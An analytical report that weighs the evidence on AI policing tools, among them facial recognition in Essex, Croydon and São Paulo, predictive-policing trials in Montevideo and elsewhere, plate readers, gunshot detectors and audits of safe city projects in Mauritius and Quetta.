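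Both tests found that the software recognised Black men best. In Cambridge's results, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, it would identify about ten more of the Black people. The laboratory measured recognition rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men but could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. With a gap like that, a Black suspect is more likely to be caught than a white suspect wanted for the same offence. Essex paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days, and cited the Cambridge finding as one reason. Corsight then modified the software, and Essex resumed deployments in April 2026.

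### What the rates mean in a crowd

If a million people pass a camera and 100 of them are on a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory's rates imply that the software will correctly flag 89 of the 100. It will also wrongly flag 0.017% of the other 999,900, or about 170 people, so roughly two in three alerts will be false. Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts when the people sought are a tiny part of the crowd.

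| True positive rate | Watchlist | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% (laboratory) | 180,000 | 89 | 1,700 | 5% |
| 89% (laboratory) | 18,000 | 89 | 170 | 34% |
| 89% (laboratory) | 1,800 | 89 | 17 | 84% |
| 50.7% (Cambridge) | 1,800 | 51 | 17 | 75% |

The table assumes that 100 wanted people pass the camera however long the list is, which understates the accuracy of alerts from long lists. If a list ten times as long meant ten times as many wanted passers-by, the share of correct alerts would stay the same. In practice the share probably falls as lists grow, because police tend to start with the people most likely to be in that town and then add others who live hundreds of miles away.

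British guidance suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. Software that only just met that standard would produce 1,000 false alerts and 89 correct ones in this crowd.

*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that University of Essex researchers observed six early trials in London and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct. Recent police figures are far better. By February 2026, Essex Police had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, with 350 positive alerts and four false ones. At the laboratory's rate for a list of 1,800, we would expect about 45 false alerts from that many scans.

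The difference has several possible explanations. The laboratory's rate is imprecise. Essex's crowds are probably whiter than the laboratory's volunteers, and none of the 168 white volunteers had a false alert at 55. The police may also be counting some false alerts as correct. For 16 deployments on their website, Essex Police list 145 alerts, all counted as positive, but only 118 stops. Nobody seems to have confirmed the identity of the other 27 people in person, so some may have been lookalikes.

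The published figures are also inconsistent in places. The website gives the number of faces scanned in the 76 deployments as 108,000, about a twenty-fourth of Jennings's total. It gives the chance of a false alert as less than 0.2%, or 1 in 500, and in the same sentence as fewer than 1 in 57,000. For one deployment it lists an "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alert. It attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images, but Jennings describes one of the images as reasonable and another as well above the recommended file size.

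That last image showed a missing child in profile, and the software wrongly matched it to a passer-by with a score of 75. No false alert in the laboratory test scored above 61. The test's watchlist contained only custody photographs, but a real watchlist also includes whatever pictures families of missing people can find.

### From alerts to arrests

Police forces prefer to report arrests, which are easy to count and plainly useful.

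| Deployments | Number | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | False alerts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, before the pause | 76 | 2,586,230 | 120 | 21,600 | 4 |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 22 | 353,000 | 57 | 6,200 | 0 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | over 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 | 1 |

The second row comes from a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The third comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, which covers the force's first trial of fixed cameras. The force mounted them on street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street in south London.

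Croydon produced eight times as many arrests per face scanned as Essex did before its pause. Accuracy cannot explain that gap, because software that missed half the people on the list would at most double its arrests if it recognised everyone. The number of wanted people in the crowd probably matters much more. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot and earlier deployments there had gone well, and 61% of the offences that led to the arrests had taken place in Croydon.

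The software also misses some people on the watchlist, and arrest figures don't include them. If Essex's 350 alerts represent 89% of the listed people who walked past, the software missed about 40 others, or about 340 if the alerts represent 50.7%.

Sources disagree about what the arrests are for. The police announcement begins with people wanted for kidnap, rape and serious sexual assault. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, a critical report by a member of the London Assembly, says the police use the technology mainly to arrest people for theft. Both accounts can be true, because the announcement gives examples and a count of 37 arrests for breaching court conditions, but no full breakdown by offence. If the aim is to reduce crime, focusing on theft is not a failing, because a persistent shoplifter may account for more recorded offences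 than a man wanted for a single assault.

It is harder to tell how many of the 173 people the police would have caught anyway. One of them, a woman wanted over an assault in 2004, had been at large for more than 20 years, so it is fair to credit the cameras with her arrest. Another was wanted for a rape committed in November, during the pilot, and detectives might well have found him by other means. Police could estimate the cameras' effect by comparing how long similar suspects stay at large in places with and without them.

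"One arrest every 35 minutes" measures arrests against the time the cameras were running. Specialist officers and neighbourhood teams attended every operation, but the announcement does not give their numbers. If 15 officers worked each one, there would be one arrest for about every nine officer-hours, which a chief constable could compare with the rate for a warrant team visiting homes.

### Did crime fall in Croydon?

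The Metropolitan Police say that crime "in the area" fell by 10.5% during the six-month pilot compared with the same period a year earlier, and that offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Comparing the same months removes seasonal effects. The announcement gives no crime counts, no boundary for the area and no figures for similar high streets without the cameras.

To rule out chance for a 10.5% fall, the area would need to have recorded more than about 660 crimes in the first period, or rather more given the extra variation in real crime counts. A busy high street and its surroundings may well have had that many. Crime in a place chosen as a hotspot also tends to fall afterwards through regression to the mean. The force described the 21% fall as the biggest of the reductions, so it is the one most likely to be partly due to luck.

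The cameras ran for about 101 hours during the six-month pilot (173 arrests at one every 35 minutes), or just over four hours per operation. Six months contain nearly 4,400 hours. If crime were spread evenly over the day and stopped completely whenever the cameras were running, total crime would have fallen by about 2.3%. The police presumably chose busier hours, but even if crime was normally three times as frequent then, the cameras could have prevented at most about 7% while they were running. The rest of a 10.5% fall, from about a third of it to more than three quarters under these two assumptions, would have to come from effects that lasted after the operations ended.

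Arrests could have such an effect. If the area had recorded 2,000 crimes in the earlier period (an invented figure), a fall of 10.5% would be 210 crimes, so each of the 173 arrests would have had to prevent about 1.2 crimes there before the end of March. That is quite possible for a prolific thief who went to prison, but much less likely for someone who had breached a bail condition and was home the next day. Wanted people may also have started to avoid the high street, but some of them will then have gone to another one. The force could test the claim with data it already has, by publishing monthly crime counts for Croydon and a few comparable town centres over several years.

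Cambridge researchers ran something closer to an independent test in Essex, examining whether deployments affected crime levels. Big Brother Watch (2026) describes the result as "no noticeable impact" during or after deployments. The group campaigns against the technology, so its summary needs some caution, but the result is what one would expect. Before the pause, Essex made fewer than two arrests per deployment, over 76 deployments in about a year. Any effect of a van parked for a few hours would be very hard to see in a county's crime figures.

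### São Paulo

São Paulo is closer to the typical buyer of an exported system. It is a very large city in a middle-income country, with permanent cameras and a municipal guard that responds to alerts. The *Relatório de Transparência* published by the city's Smart Sampa programme covers the first six months of face matching, from 21 November 2024 to 21 May 2025. The software sends an alert when the similarity score is 90% or higher. An operator checks the pictures, the video and the national database of arrest warrants before sending a patrol.

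| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Arrested | 1,153 |
| Taken to a police station and released: warrant no longer valid | 53 |
| Taken to a police station and released: face-match error or doubt | 23 |
| Taken to a police station and released: other errors in the records | 6 |
| Released in the street after showing documents | 11 |
| Total stopped | 1,246 |

About 93% of the people stopped were under a valid warrant, a good result if the aim is to find fugitives. But officers took 82 people, or one in 15, to a police station before releasing them. The city says that nobody was arrested because of a face-match error, and the Metropolitan Police make a similar claim. São Paulo's claim is accurate only if being driven to a station and having one's fingerprints checked does not count as an arrest.

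Out-of-date warrants caused more than twice as many of these wrongful detentions as face matching did. Courts had cancelled the warrants, or the person had been acquitted or pardoned, but nobody had updated the database. Of these 53 cases, 27 concerned unpaid child maintenance. Better facial recognition software would not have prevented any of them. A city whose court records are worse than Brazil's should expect more such cases.

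Nearly half of the arrests (540) fall into a category labelled "others", which includes unpaid maintenance, traffic offences and environmental crimes. These arrests enforce court orders but are unlikely to reduce the robbery rate much. The report gives no race for 59% of those arrested, because their warrants did not record it, so outsiders cannot use the report to check whether the system disproportionately affects Black residents.

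The city advertises the arrests on an electronic counter in public places, nicknamed the *prisômetro*. Breno de Carvalho Monteiro, a law student, calls this political marketing in a conference volume edited by Pinto, Guerra and colleagues (*Internet*, 2025), and contrasts it with a 2025 study by Bruno Pantaleão and Pablo Nunes. The study used difference-in-differences and found no statistically significant effect on robbery, theft or homicide between February 2024 and July 2025. It also found no significant rise in arrests, either of people caught in the act or of people with warrants against them.

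The arrest result is more surprising, given that the city counted 1,153 arrests in six months. The new arrests may have been too few to stand out in the total for a city of that size. Alternatively, the municipal guard may have caught people whom the state police would otherwise have arrested, in which case the counter would reflect a change in who makes the arrests.

Monteiro's claim that the programme did not help to reduce crime is stronger than these results allow, because the study may have missed a small effect. The study's 17-month period also begins in February 2024, but according to the city, face matching started only in late November of that year. For about nine of those months, the programme had cameras without live matching, which would dilute any effect of the software. A fairer test would start in November 2024 and compare districts by how many matching cameras each had.

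## Trials of crime prediction, number-plate readers and gunshot detectors

Uruguay's interior ministry imported crime-prediction software from the United States and randomly chose which Montevideo precincts would use it. Few buyers of policing technology do this, and the trial is the strongest test of an exported AI policing tool. Crime did not differ significantly between precincts with the software and those that relied on the city's own analysts.

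### Montevideo

Uruguay's interior ministry bought a licence for the PredPol software near the end of 2013, according to Eticas Foundation's *Uruguay's Ministry of the Interior Invests in Predictive Policing*. PredPol uses the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where more will happen, and marks those areas on a map as boxes about 150 metres across.

In early 2015, the city's 25 precincts were randomly split into two groups. According to ministry slides in *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* (2015), published by the Latin American development bank CAF, PredPol's software marked ten boxes on the map for each eight-hour shift in one group, and patrol cars rotated between them, stopping for 10 to 15 minutes at each. In the other group, analysts mapped the worst areas once a month, and cars rotated between those in the same way.

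PredPol therefore redrew its map about 90 times a month and the analysts redrew theirs once, yet the slides report that both predicted crime equally well and that robbery followed a similar course in both halves. One explanation is that Montevideo's hot spots hardly move, so a monthly map is good enough to find them. About a hundred street corners account for most of the city's robberies, according to *¿Cómo evitar el delito urbano?* (2018), by the Inter-American Development Bank and Uruguay's Ministry of the Interior. Another explanation is that patrols often failed to turn up, which would have limited the benefit of a better map. The slides mention "serious difficulties" in delivering the planned amount of police presence.

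The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations in the crime rate, at a 10% significance level, which is looser than the usual 5%. If the standard deviation was half the average rate, that is a difference of about 13% to 15%, and the trial would probably have missed a 5% advantage for either the software or the analysts.

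Both halves received targeted patrols, so the trial measured what the software added to the analysts' work. A city with no analysts might gain more from the software, but it may also lack the mapped crime records the software needs.

A second experiment tested patrols in the 25th precinct in June and July 2015. Five of PredPol's ten boxes were chosen at random as priorities for each day and shift, and a specially trained task force patrolled some of the targeted places. Its officers spent 20% more time at their assigned sites than officers without the training. Robberies were 30% lower, but only in high-crime shifts, and nearby areas seemed to benefit too. The 30% is probably an overestimate, because it comes from one precinct and one subset of shifts. The result still suggests that getting officers to the right place at the right time matters more than who chose the place.

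Uruguay acted on that. By 2018 the ministry had settled on maps of individual street segments, which its own staff made from police records. Since 2016 it has run a dedicated patrol programme, PADO, which sends officers to the segments with the most crime at the hours when crime is highest and uses software to check their GPS positions. The ministry considers PADO a success and has reinforced it, according to the Government of Uruguay (2024). The ministry's statistics should be read with some care. One chapter of the 2018 book reports that robbery fell by an average of 11% a year over the previous five years, while another reports that it rose by 35.6% in Montevideo between 2010 and 2015.

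The same book evaluates the wider police reform of 2013 to 2015, in which PredPol was one element among many. The force grew from about 20 patrol vehicles to 100 and from 280 patrol officers to 600. The economist Alejandro Cid used difference-in-differences to compare Montevideo with two towns just outside it, and found that robberies fell by between 1.2% and 3.2% relative to those towns. The result was weaker, and sometimes disappeared, when the comparison was with the whole neighbouring department. The ministry says that moving patrol units closer to emergencies cut the average response time in the most urgent cases from 30 minutes to seven. Huawei claimed almost the same improvement, from 30 minutes to eight, for its command centre in Kenya.

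### Los Angeles, Kent and Shreveport

PredPol's best evidence comes from trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested a model borrowed from seismology, in which each crime raises the risk of more crimes nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. In simple form, for one box on the map:

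expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ · ω · e^(−ω·d)

Here μ is the box's background rate, d is the number of days since each past crime, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime triggers, and ω sets how fast the extra risk fades. As an invented example, take a box with a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. The day after a burglary, the expected number rises to 0.038. A month later it is back to about 0.021. Even though the model is correct that the risk nearly doubled, there is still a 96% chance of no burglary in that box the day after the first one.

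In the PredPol trials, as in Montevideo, analysts planned the comparison group's patrols. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that PredPol predicted crime better than the analysts and modestly reduced it, but also that several of the researchers held a financial stake in PredPol. That stake is a good reason to want a replication, and in Montevideo PredPol only matched the analysts.

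The evidence that PredPol reduced crime is also weaker than the evidence for its predictions. Mastrobuoni (2019), in *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, points out that it was not experimental. The trial randomly assigned who drew the map, but not how long officers stayed in the boxes, and the claim is that an extra minute of patrol was associated with a larger fall in crime on PredPol's missions than on the analysts'. Officers have more time to patrol the boxes on quiet days, which would make patrols look effective even if they did nothing. That bias should affect the analysts' missions as well, so it may not explain the whole difference.

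In Shreveport, Louisiana, the police department built its own forecasting model, and RAND, an American research organisation, evaluated it in a randomised trial. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. The trial had only three districts in each group, and the control districts used overtime to run their own operations at recent hot spots. It was therefore another comparison of two kinds of map, with far fewer districts than the Montevideo trial.

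*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, reports that property crime fell by 35% in the first four months in one place where an officer worked full time on the project. The fall did not last. Commanders had trouble keeping up the planned patrols, so the Shreveport results may reflect the department more than its model. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends that future trials give both groups the same operations and effort, and measure whether forecast maps send officers to different places from ordinary hot spot maps. If both maps send officers to the same places, a trial can't find a difference between them.

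### Plainfield's 23,631 predictions

The most quoted failure of crime prediction is from Plainfield, New Jersey, a town of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared 23,631 predictions by PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, with crimes reported to local police between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime. The match rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

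The share of forecasts that match a recorded crime is a poor measure of whether the software prevents crime. If a patrol goes to a marked box and scares off a burglar, the forecast was right but counts as a miss. The Markup sensibly left out the 129 boxes that police had visited, but its analysis therefore tests only forecasts that nobody acted on.

Even as a test of forecasting, the match rate needs to be compared with the rate for boxes picked at random. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a town that never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day, so most had to fail however good the model was. In a hypothetical town of 600 boxes with one burglary a day, split evenly between two shifts, a random box would match 0.08% of the time, and a forecaster who managed 0.1% would be almost worthless. If the town had only one burglary a week, the same 0.1% would be about eight times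 better than chance.

Plainfield paid US$20,500 for the first year of the software and US$15,500 for an extension. Officials told The Markup that they never used it to direct patrols, and that the 129 visits were cars that happened to be passing. But the company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant as saying that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and loved the results. None of the other 37 police departments The Markup asked could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction.

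An importing city might have a worse problem, because the software learns from recorded crime. Where officers avoid registering cases, as in Lahore, the forecasts would partly reflect which stations record crime honestly. Extra patrols can then add to the distortion, because they record more crime wherever they go and so keep those places at the top of the list. R Street cites a simulation with drug-arrest records from Oakland, California, in which a PredPol-style model concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods because past enforcement had focused there.

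### Milan's serial robbers

The best evidence in favour of prediction software is from Milan, but it concerns a different kind of program. KeyCrime, which police officer Mario Venturi wrote in his spare time, looks for series of shop and bank robberies by the same people and predicts where and when they will strike next.

Milan's patrol system gave Mastrobuoni an unusually good natural experiment. Two forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, patrol the city and swap sectors about every six hours. Only the Polizia used KeyCrime. Which force handled a robbery therefore depended on the hour and the place in a way robbers were unlikely to plan around.

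The two forces solved the same share of first robberies in a series, when the software had no earlier robberies to analyse. For later robberies in the series, the Polizia were eight percentage points more likely to make an arrest. The two forces together solved 14% of cases in the city. The Polizia's advantage also appeared only after they had interviewed the victims and updated the predictions, which took about a day. If the Polizia were simply more competent, they should also have done better on first robberies and before the update, so the software, or the analysis that came with it, very probably caused the gain.

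It is less certain that KeyCrime reduced crime, but the numbers make it plausible. Of the robbers whom the police could link to another robbery, 60% struck again within a week. Suppose the Polizia solved 18% of robberies and the Carabinieri 10%. A group that kept robbing until it was arrested would then commit about ten robberies in a city policed only by the Carabinieri, and between five and six in one policed only by the Polizia. Figures from the Italian Banking Association, which do not depend on police records, show that bank robberies in Milan had been rising compared with other large Italian cities, then turned sharply downwards around January 2008, when KeyCrime became fully operational. This is a single change in one city, so something else may have contributed.

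KeyCrime was used against commercial robbery, a crime that suits it. Only about 13 groups were active in a typical month, they tended to return to the same kind of business at the same time of day, and nearly every victim had a reason to call the police. Pickpocketing in a city centre has none of these advantages. Venturi later ran a company to sell the software in other Italian cities and abroad. A foreign buyer would need interviews and case records as detailed as Milan's.

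### The review said to have found six strong studies

Of the 161 studies of predictive policing in the 2024 review, only six tried a prediction in real policing. The other 155 tested models on past data. Only three of the six checked for displacement, and one gave no information about a control group. People often cite the review as having found that only these six had strong evidence. R Street describes them as randomised, tested in the field and designed to account for displacement, which is a stricter standard than the review used.

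| Place | What police did | Comparison | Displacement checked? | Result in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowell, US | Tailored solutions at hot spots ranked by emergency calls | Random half of 34 hot spots | Yes | Calls down 19.8% |
| Indianapolis, US | Patrols at places with high "social harm", including drug overdoses | Patrols at ordinary crime hot spots | Yes | Less violent crime at the social harm spots only |
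| Philadelphia, US | Three different responses to forecasts | Untreated districts | Yes | Property crime down 31% with one response |
| Nashville, US | Visible enforcement at crash sites | None described | No | Fewer crash deaths and injuries |
| Cardiff, UK | Patrols and cameras guided by hospital data on violence | Other British cities | No | Fewer serious injuries, more minor ones |
| Shreveport, US | Patrols at forecast locations | Three control districts | No | No significant effect |

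Five of the six studies in the review reported some benefit, so it is more encouraging than the usual citation implies. But it has little to do with the systems vendors export. It excluded models that use only the police's own crime data, which left out PredPol as Montevideo and Los Angeles used it. Lowell's officers ranked addresses by the number of emergency calls and worked on the problems they found there, and Nashville's study was about road safety. None of the six studies took place in a typical importing country. The reviewers conclude that policymakers need more evidence, and suspect that disappointing trials are less likely to be published.

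### Number-plate readers

Early trials put number-plate readers on patrol cars. In one, Koper and colleagues randomly assigned 33 crime hot spots in a large American suburb to patrols with or without readers, and compared the results of 785 visits. In another, a car-theft unit in Mesa, Arizona, used either readers or manual checks, chosen at random. *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* reports that the Mesa unit found more listed cars with readers than with manual checks, but deterred no more theft. Piza likewise summarises the field experiments as showing that patrols with readers deter no more crime than patrols without them.

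The benefit to investigations looks small too. In one large department that Piza cites, detectives documented using plate readers in 5% to 7% of the cases where they could have, and the readers helped solve about 19% of those, or roughly one eligible case in a hundred. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* is somewhat more positive. It cites a study of nearly 100 readers in one city and concludes that fixed networks may help police solve more car thefts and robberies under certain conditions.

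Most cities now buy fixed readers, and the first large study of them is favourable. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, who described their own study in City Journal, compared 216 American police agencies that installed fixed readers with about 1,800 that did not. Car theft fell by about 11% in the first year relative to the comparison agencies, and other property crime did not fall as much. That pattern is hard to explain by a general improvement in policing or a change in how crime is recorded.

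The share of car thefts that police solved rose by 16%, but the rise began in the last months before the cameras went live, probably because departments buy readers as part of a wider push against car theft. If so, that push may also account for some of the 11%. The gain is also small in absolute terms, since American police solved 8.2% of car thefts in 2023 and a 16% improvement would raise that to about 9.5%.

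Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) reports that car theft fell most where it had been worst. Flock, which makes the cameras, takes this as a sign that they help most where the problem is greatest, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Flock supplied the installation dates and says it neither paid for the research nor influenced the findings.

Plate readers depend on records that a foreign buyer may not have. They can find a stolen car only if the owner reported it, somebody entered the plate in the records, and the thief did not change the plates. São Paulo's experience with expired warrants suggests the problems that out-of-date records can cause.

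### How much did cameras do in San Francisco?

San Francisco's fall in car crime is the best-known case cited in support of plate readers. Rosalsky (2026), in *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?*, examines city leaders' claim that AI-powered cameras helped cause the fall.

*Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, reports that theft from vehicles in San Francisco fell by 78% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 37% across California. If the city had followed the statewide trend, it would have had 63 thefts in 2025 for every 100 in 2022. It had 22, about 65% fewer, and something local must explain most of that difference.

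The timing makes it hard to credit the cameras with the steep decline, which began in September 2023, just after the city announced an enforcement drive with bait cars and plain-clothes officers. In a City of San Francisco statement on the results, the police chief hoped to "build on this progress with additional tools, like automated license plate readers", so the readers had not yet contributed to it. When the first 100 of 400 readers were installed, the city reported that property crime was already 33% lower than a year earlier. GrowSF credits the operation against organised crews and the people who bought stolen goods from them.

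The number-plate readers may well have helped to keep break-ins falling. The City of San Francisco describes one case in which a reader alerted police to a suspect's car, a drone filmed the break-in and followed the car, and officers disabled it and arrested three people. If a few crews commit a large share of the break-ins, arrests like that could reduce them considerably. But if San Francisco's readers had about the same effect as those in the study of 216 agencies, an 11% fall, they would account for only a small part of the city's 65% fall. The city could estimate the readers' effect more precisely by comparing neighbourhoods in the months before and after each got them.

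### Gunshot detectors

A gunshot detector is a set of microphones on roofs and poles. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang a second before another, the gun was about 340 metres closer to the first. Software can use the timings from several microphones to locate the gun and alert the police without waiting for a call.

In a 2025 study of Chicago, Piza and colleagues found that gunshot sensors and cameras, alone or together, did not raise the share of fatal or non-fatal shootings that police solved, even though faster alerts should help officers find casings, witnesses and wounded people. City Journal likewise concludes from the wider research that the sensors deliver faster alerts and more evidence, but often not the results that cities bought them for.

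Gunshot detectors exported to cities such as Cape Town could do better or worse than Chicago's. They add most where residents rarely call the police after hearing shots, which is more likely where gangs intimidate witnesses or people distrust the police. They add least where no patrol is free to respond. In some cities, residents rarely report shots and patrols are also unavailable.

Gunshot detectors are also hard to evaluate because the buyer has no sensor counts from before installation. Recorded gunfire will jump when sensor alerts replace phone calls. A later fall in alerts might mean less shooting or broken microphones. Hospital admissions for gunshot wounds would be a better measure because they do not depend on the sensors or the police.

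### Real-time crime centres

Real-time crime centres are the American equivalent of the command centre in a safe city system. Staff bring together camera feeds, plate readers, gunshot alerts and crime forecasts, and use them to direct patrols and detectives. Chicago put such centres in its police districts, and studies have found better results for the centres than for the devices that supply their data. Piza cites a 2019 evaluation that found falls of roughly 3% to 17% across ten categories of serious crime after the centres opened, and a 2024 study that found they raised the share of violent crimes solved by about 5%. The 2025 study of shootings found that police were 19% to 24% more likely to solve a non-fatal shooting in a district with an active centre.

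This is the strongest support in the American research for linking the parts of a safe city system, but it comes from a few cities, and the centres differ widely in staffing and methods. Of the 40 large American cities that Piza checked, 25 have a centre, and 17 of those 25 recorded fewer homicides in 2025 than in 2019. We can learn little from this without the same figure for the 15 cities without a centre. Piza concludes that surveillance technology probably played a minimal role in the national fall in homicides.

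### What police do with the output

Philadelphia's trial isolates the effect of the police response better than any other, because every treated district received the same kind of forecast. In some districts, commanders only told officers where the forecast boxes were. In others, a marked car patrolled the boxes, and in a third group an unmarked car did. The 31% fall in property crime came with the marked cars, and the review reports no effect from unmarked ones. None of the three responses reduced violent crime, but it was too rare in the boxes for the trial to measure well.

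Lists of high-risk people follow the same pattern. Chicago began scoring residents in 2012 on their risk of shooting somebody or being shot, and by 2016 more than 280,000 had a score high enough to interest the police. According to R Street, RAND found that being on the first version of the list made a person more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. By contrast, programmes that identify a few high-risk people and offer them help along with a direct warning have reduced violence in most evaluations.

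The effect of a crime forecast depends heavily on how police respond to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast marks the places where 10% of a city's street crime would happen, patrols reach half of those places, and a visit prevents 20% of the crime there. The tool then prevents 10% × 50% × 20%, or 1%, of the city's street crime. Better software that marks places with 15% of the crime would raise that to 1.5%, while getting patrols to all of the original places would raise it to 2%.

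Uruguay's ministry came to much the same view after its trial. In its slides, the ministry recommends a full-time patrol corps, extra pay, constant monitoring of patrols, training for the analysts and outside evaluation. The only lesson it draws about new technology is about how it affects the image of the police.

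## What audits and outside investigations of deployed systems have found

Studies of Montevideo, Medellín and Milan depended mostly on data that police or ministries chose to share. Public auditors have the legal power to demand it. Almost every country has a supreme audit institution, the highest public auditor, which checks the government's accounts and usually reports to parliament. Many also carry out performance audits, which assess whether spending achieved its purpose. For a safe city system, that should include checking whether crime fell.

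Auditors have examined police or city cameras in Mauritius, Pakistan, Kenya, India and Australia. They have learned a lot about bad contracts and broken equipment but have rarely measured the effect on crime. In Mauritius, they could not see the contracts.

### Mauritius

The Mauritian police lease their safe city system from Mauritius Telecom, the country's main phone company, and the technology comes from Huawei. L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021), an article in a Mauritian newspaper, quotes the National Audit Office's findings for 2019–20 at length. Over 20 years, the police will pay US$410 million for the cameras and command centre, US$9.3 million for steel poles and US$46 million for radios. The total is US$465.3 million before tax. (The IDS study's figure of US$456 million appears to be the same sum without the poles.)

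The payment schedule works out at about US$19.6 million a year for the first seven years and US$24.6 million in the eighth, when the equipment will be oldest. The increase could be reasonable if it covers replacement cameras, but an auditor would need the contract to check, and the police refused to hand over the lease agreements because of a confidentiality clause.

The Mauritian constitution gives the auditors access to all government accounts, and the Director of Audit has the same protection against dismissal as a judge. *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers*, a legal column by Lex in the weekly Mauritius Times, quotes the clause from one of the leases, which bars the recipient of "proprietary information" from passing it to a third party without written permission from the side that disclosed it. The police could therefore have asked Mauritius Telecom for permission,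 but neither newspaper reports that they did.

Pravind Jugnauth, then prime minister, told parliament that the Director of Audit should have asked the Attorney General for a ruling. L'Express reports that somebody had sought the Attorney General's advice, without naming the person. Lex replies that the law Jugnauth cited covers questions about the meaning of legislation, not the meaning of a clause in a lease, and that the Attorney General is a politician who was unlikely to rule against the government. The first point seems right to me in both law and common sense, since otherwise any ministry could escape an audit by signing a confidentiality clause.

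Auditors received no evidence that anyone had assessed whether the lease payments for Mauritius's Safe City project were fair, according to the audit report that Lex quotes. L'Express' *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* (2022) reprints a paper from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, that draws on interviews with politicians, journalists and insiders. An unnamed insider said the project grew out of an unsolicited offer from Huawei in 2015, when the police were only discussing an upgrade of their existing cameras. The government then skipped competitive bidding under a rule that lets the prime minister exempt purchases for national security. China's Exim Bank lent Mauritius Telecom the money, with a government guarantee.

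The auditors could still check deliveries and payments. Eighteen months after the planned completion date of June 2019, the system was not fully working, and only one of its seven sub-command centres had opened. Police staff were supervising the project without a consultant and had spent only about half of the money budgeted over three years. The auditors could not verify payments of about Rs 760 million, roughly US$20 million, because the police did not produce the documents.

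By January 2021, the police were already paying for the system but had carried out acceptance tests at only 756 of 2,000 camera sites. In these tests, a buyer checks that equipment does what the seller promised. The other sites were apparently sending footage too, so they were not necessarily faulty.

None of the findings that L'Express quotes concerns crime, although Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City* lists reducing crime among the project's aims. The government's main evidence of results was Jugnauth's statement to parliament in August 2020 that the cameras had helped to detect 101 crimes. L'Express' *From biometric ID cards to Safe City cameras* (2021) reports the figure without the period it covers or a list of cases. Face matching probably contributed to none of these detections, because Jugnauth had said two months earlier that the police would start using it only after they had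 uploaded pictures of wanted and missing people.

An audit could have compared the system's results with its cost. If each of the 4,000 cameras prevented 1.4 crimes a year, the estimate for Ecuador's cameras, the system would prevent 5,600 crimes a year at about US$3,500 each. That would be defensible, since Uruguay spends somewhat more per reported crime. If the system's only benefit were 101 solved crimes a year, each would cost about US$194,000. The government has not published figures showing which estimate is closer. Several people interviewed for the Hoover paper doubted that an island with so little crime needed the system.

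The opposition has since come to power and kept the cameras. In 2021, the Labour politician Osman Mahomed complained to L'Express about the project's lack of transparency. By July 2026, Mahomed was transport minister and planned to use the cameras to catch drivers who speed or use their phones, according to Le Mauricien's *Sur les routes*.

A month later, the politician Dev Sunassy asked the Financial Crimes Commission to investigate the renewal of the contract for the system's software and servers, Le Mauricien's *FCC* reports. Citing a whistleblower, Sunassy alleges that the authorities chose the more expensive of two bids about Rs 700 million apart. Nobody has proved this, and the more expensive bid may have been better. If his account is right, there were at least two bids this time.

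The audit office can criticise a project but cannot make the police fix it. Its report for 2024–25, as summarised by allAfrica, still found poor contract management and weak follow-up of its recommendations across government. Le Matinal's *Surprising criticism of the audit* reports an earlier count in which public bodies had resolved 20% of the issues auditors raised and had at least begun to act on about 76%.

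### Broken cameras in Quetta, Nairobi and Delhi

Auditors in Quetta, the capital of Pakistan's Balochistan province, had better access to the procurement files. Dawn's *Major anomalies found in Quetta Safe City Project* (2025) reports that the provincial assembly's Public Accounts Committee reviewed the audit findings with senior officials. According to the files, the Special Communication Organisation, a state telecoms body, won a Rs 2.28 billion contract with a score of 76.8, although a rival bidder scored 85.8. The committee called this a clear violation of procurement rules and ordered the recovery of Rs 230.3 million in illegal advance payments.

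The committee also found that 600 to 800 cameras were out of order, although the project had cost more than Rs 9 billion (about US$32 million). It concluded that the system had failed to keep citizens safe, and its chairman cited the abduction of a child at a time when most of the cameras were inactive. A working camera might have recorded the kidnappers, but one abduction cannot show the cameras' effect on crime, and Dawn reports no crime figures from the audit. Dawn also does not name a foreign supplier, so the Quetta case may be better evidence of how governments run these systems than of what exporters sell.

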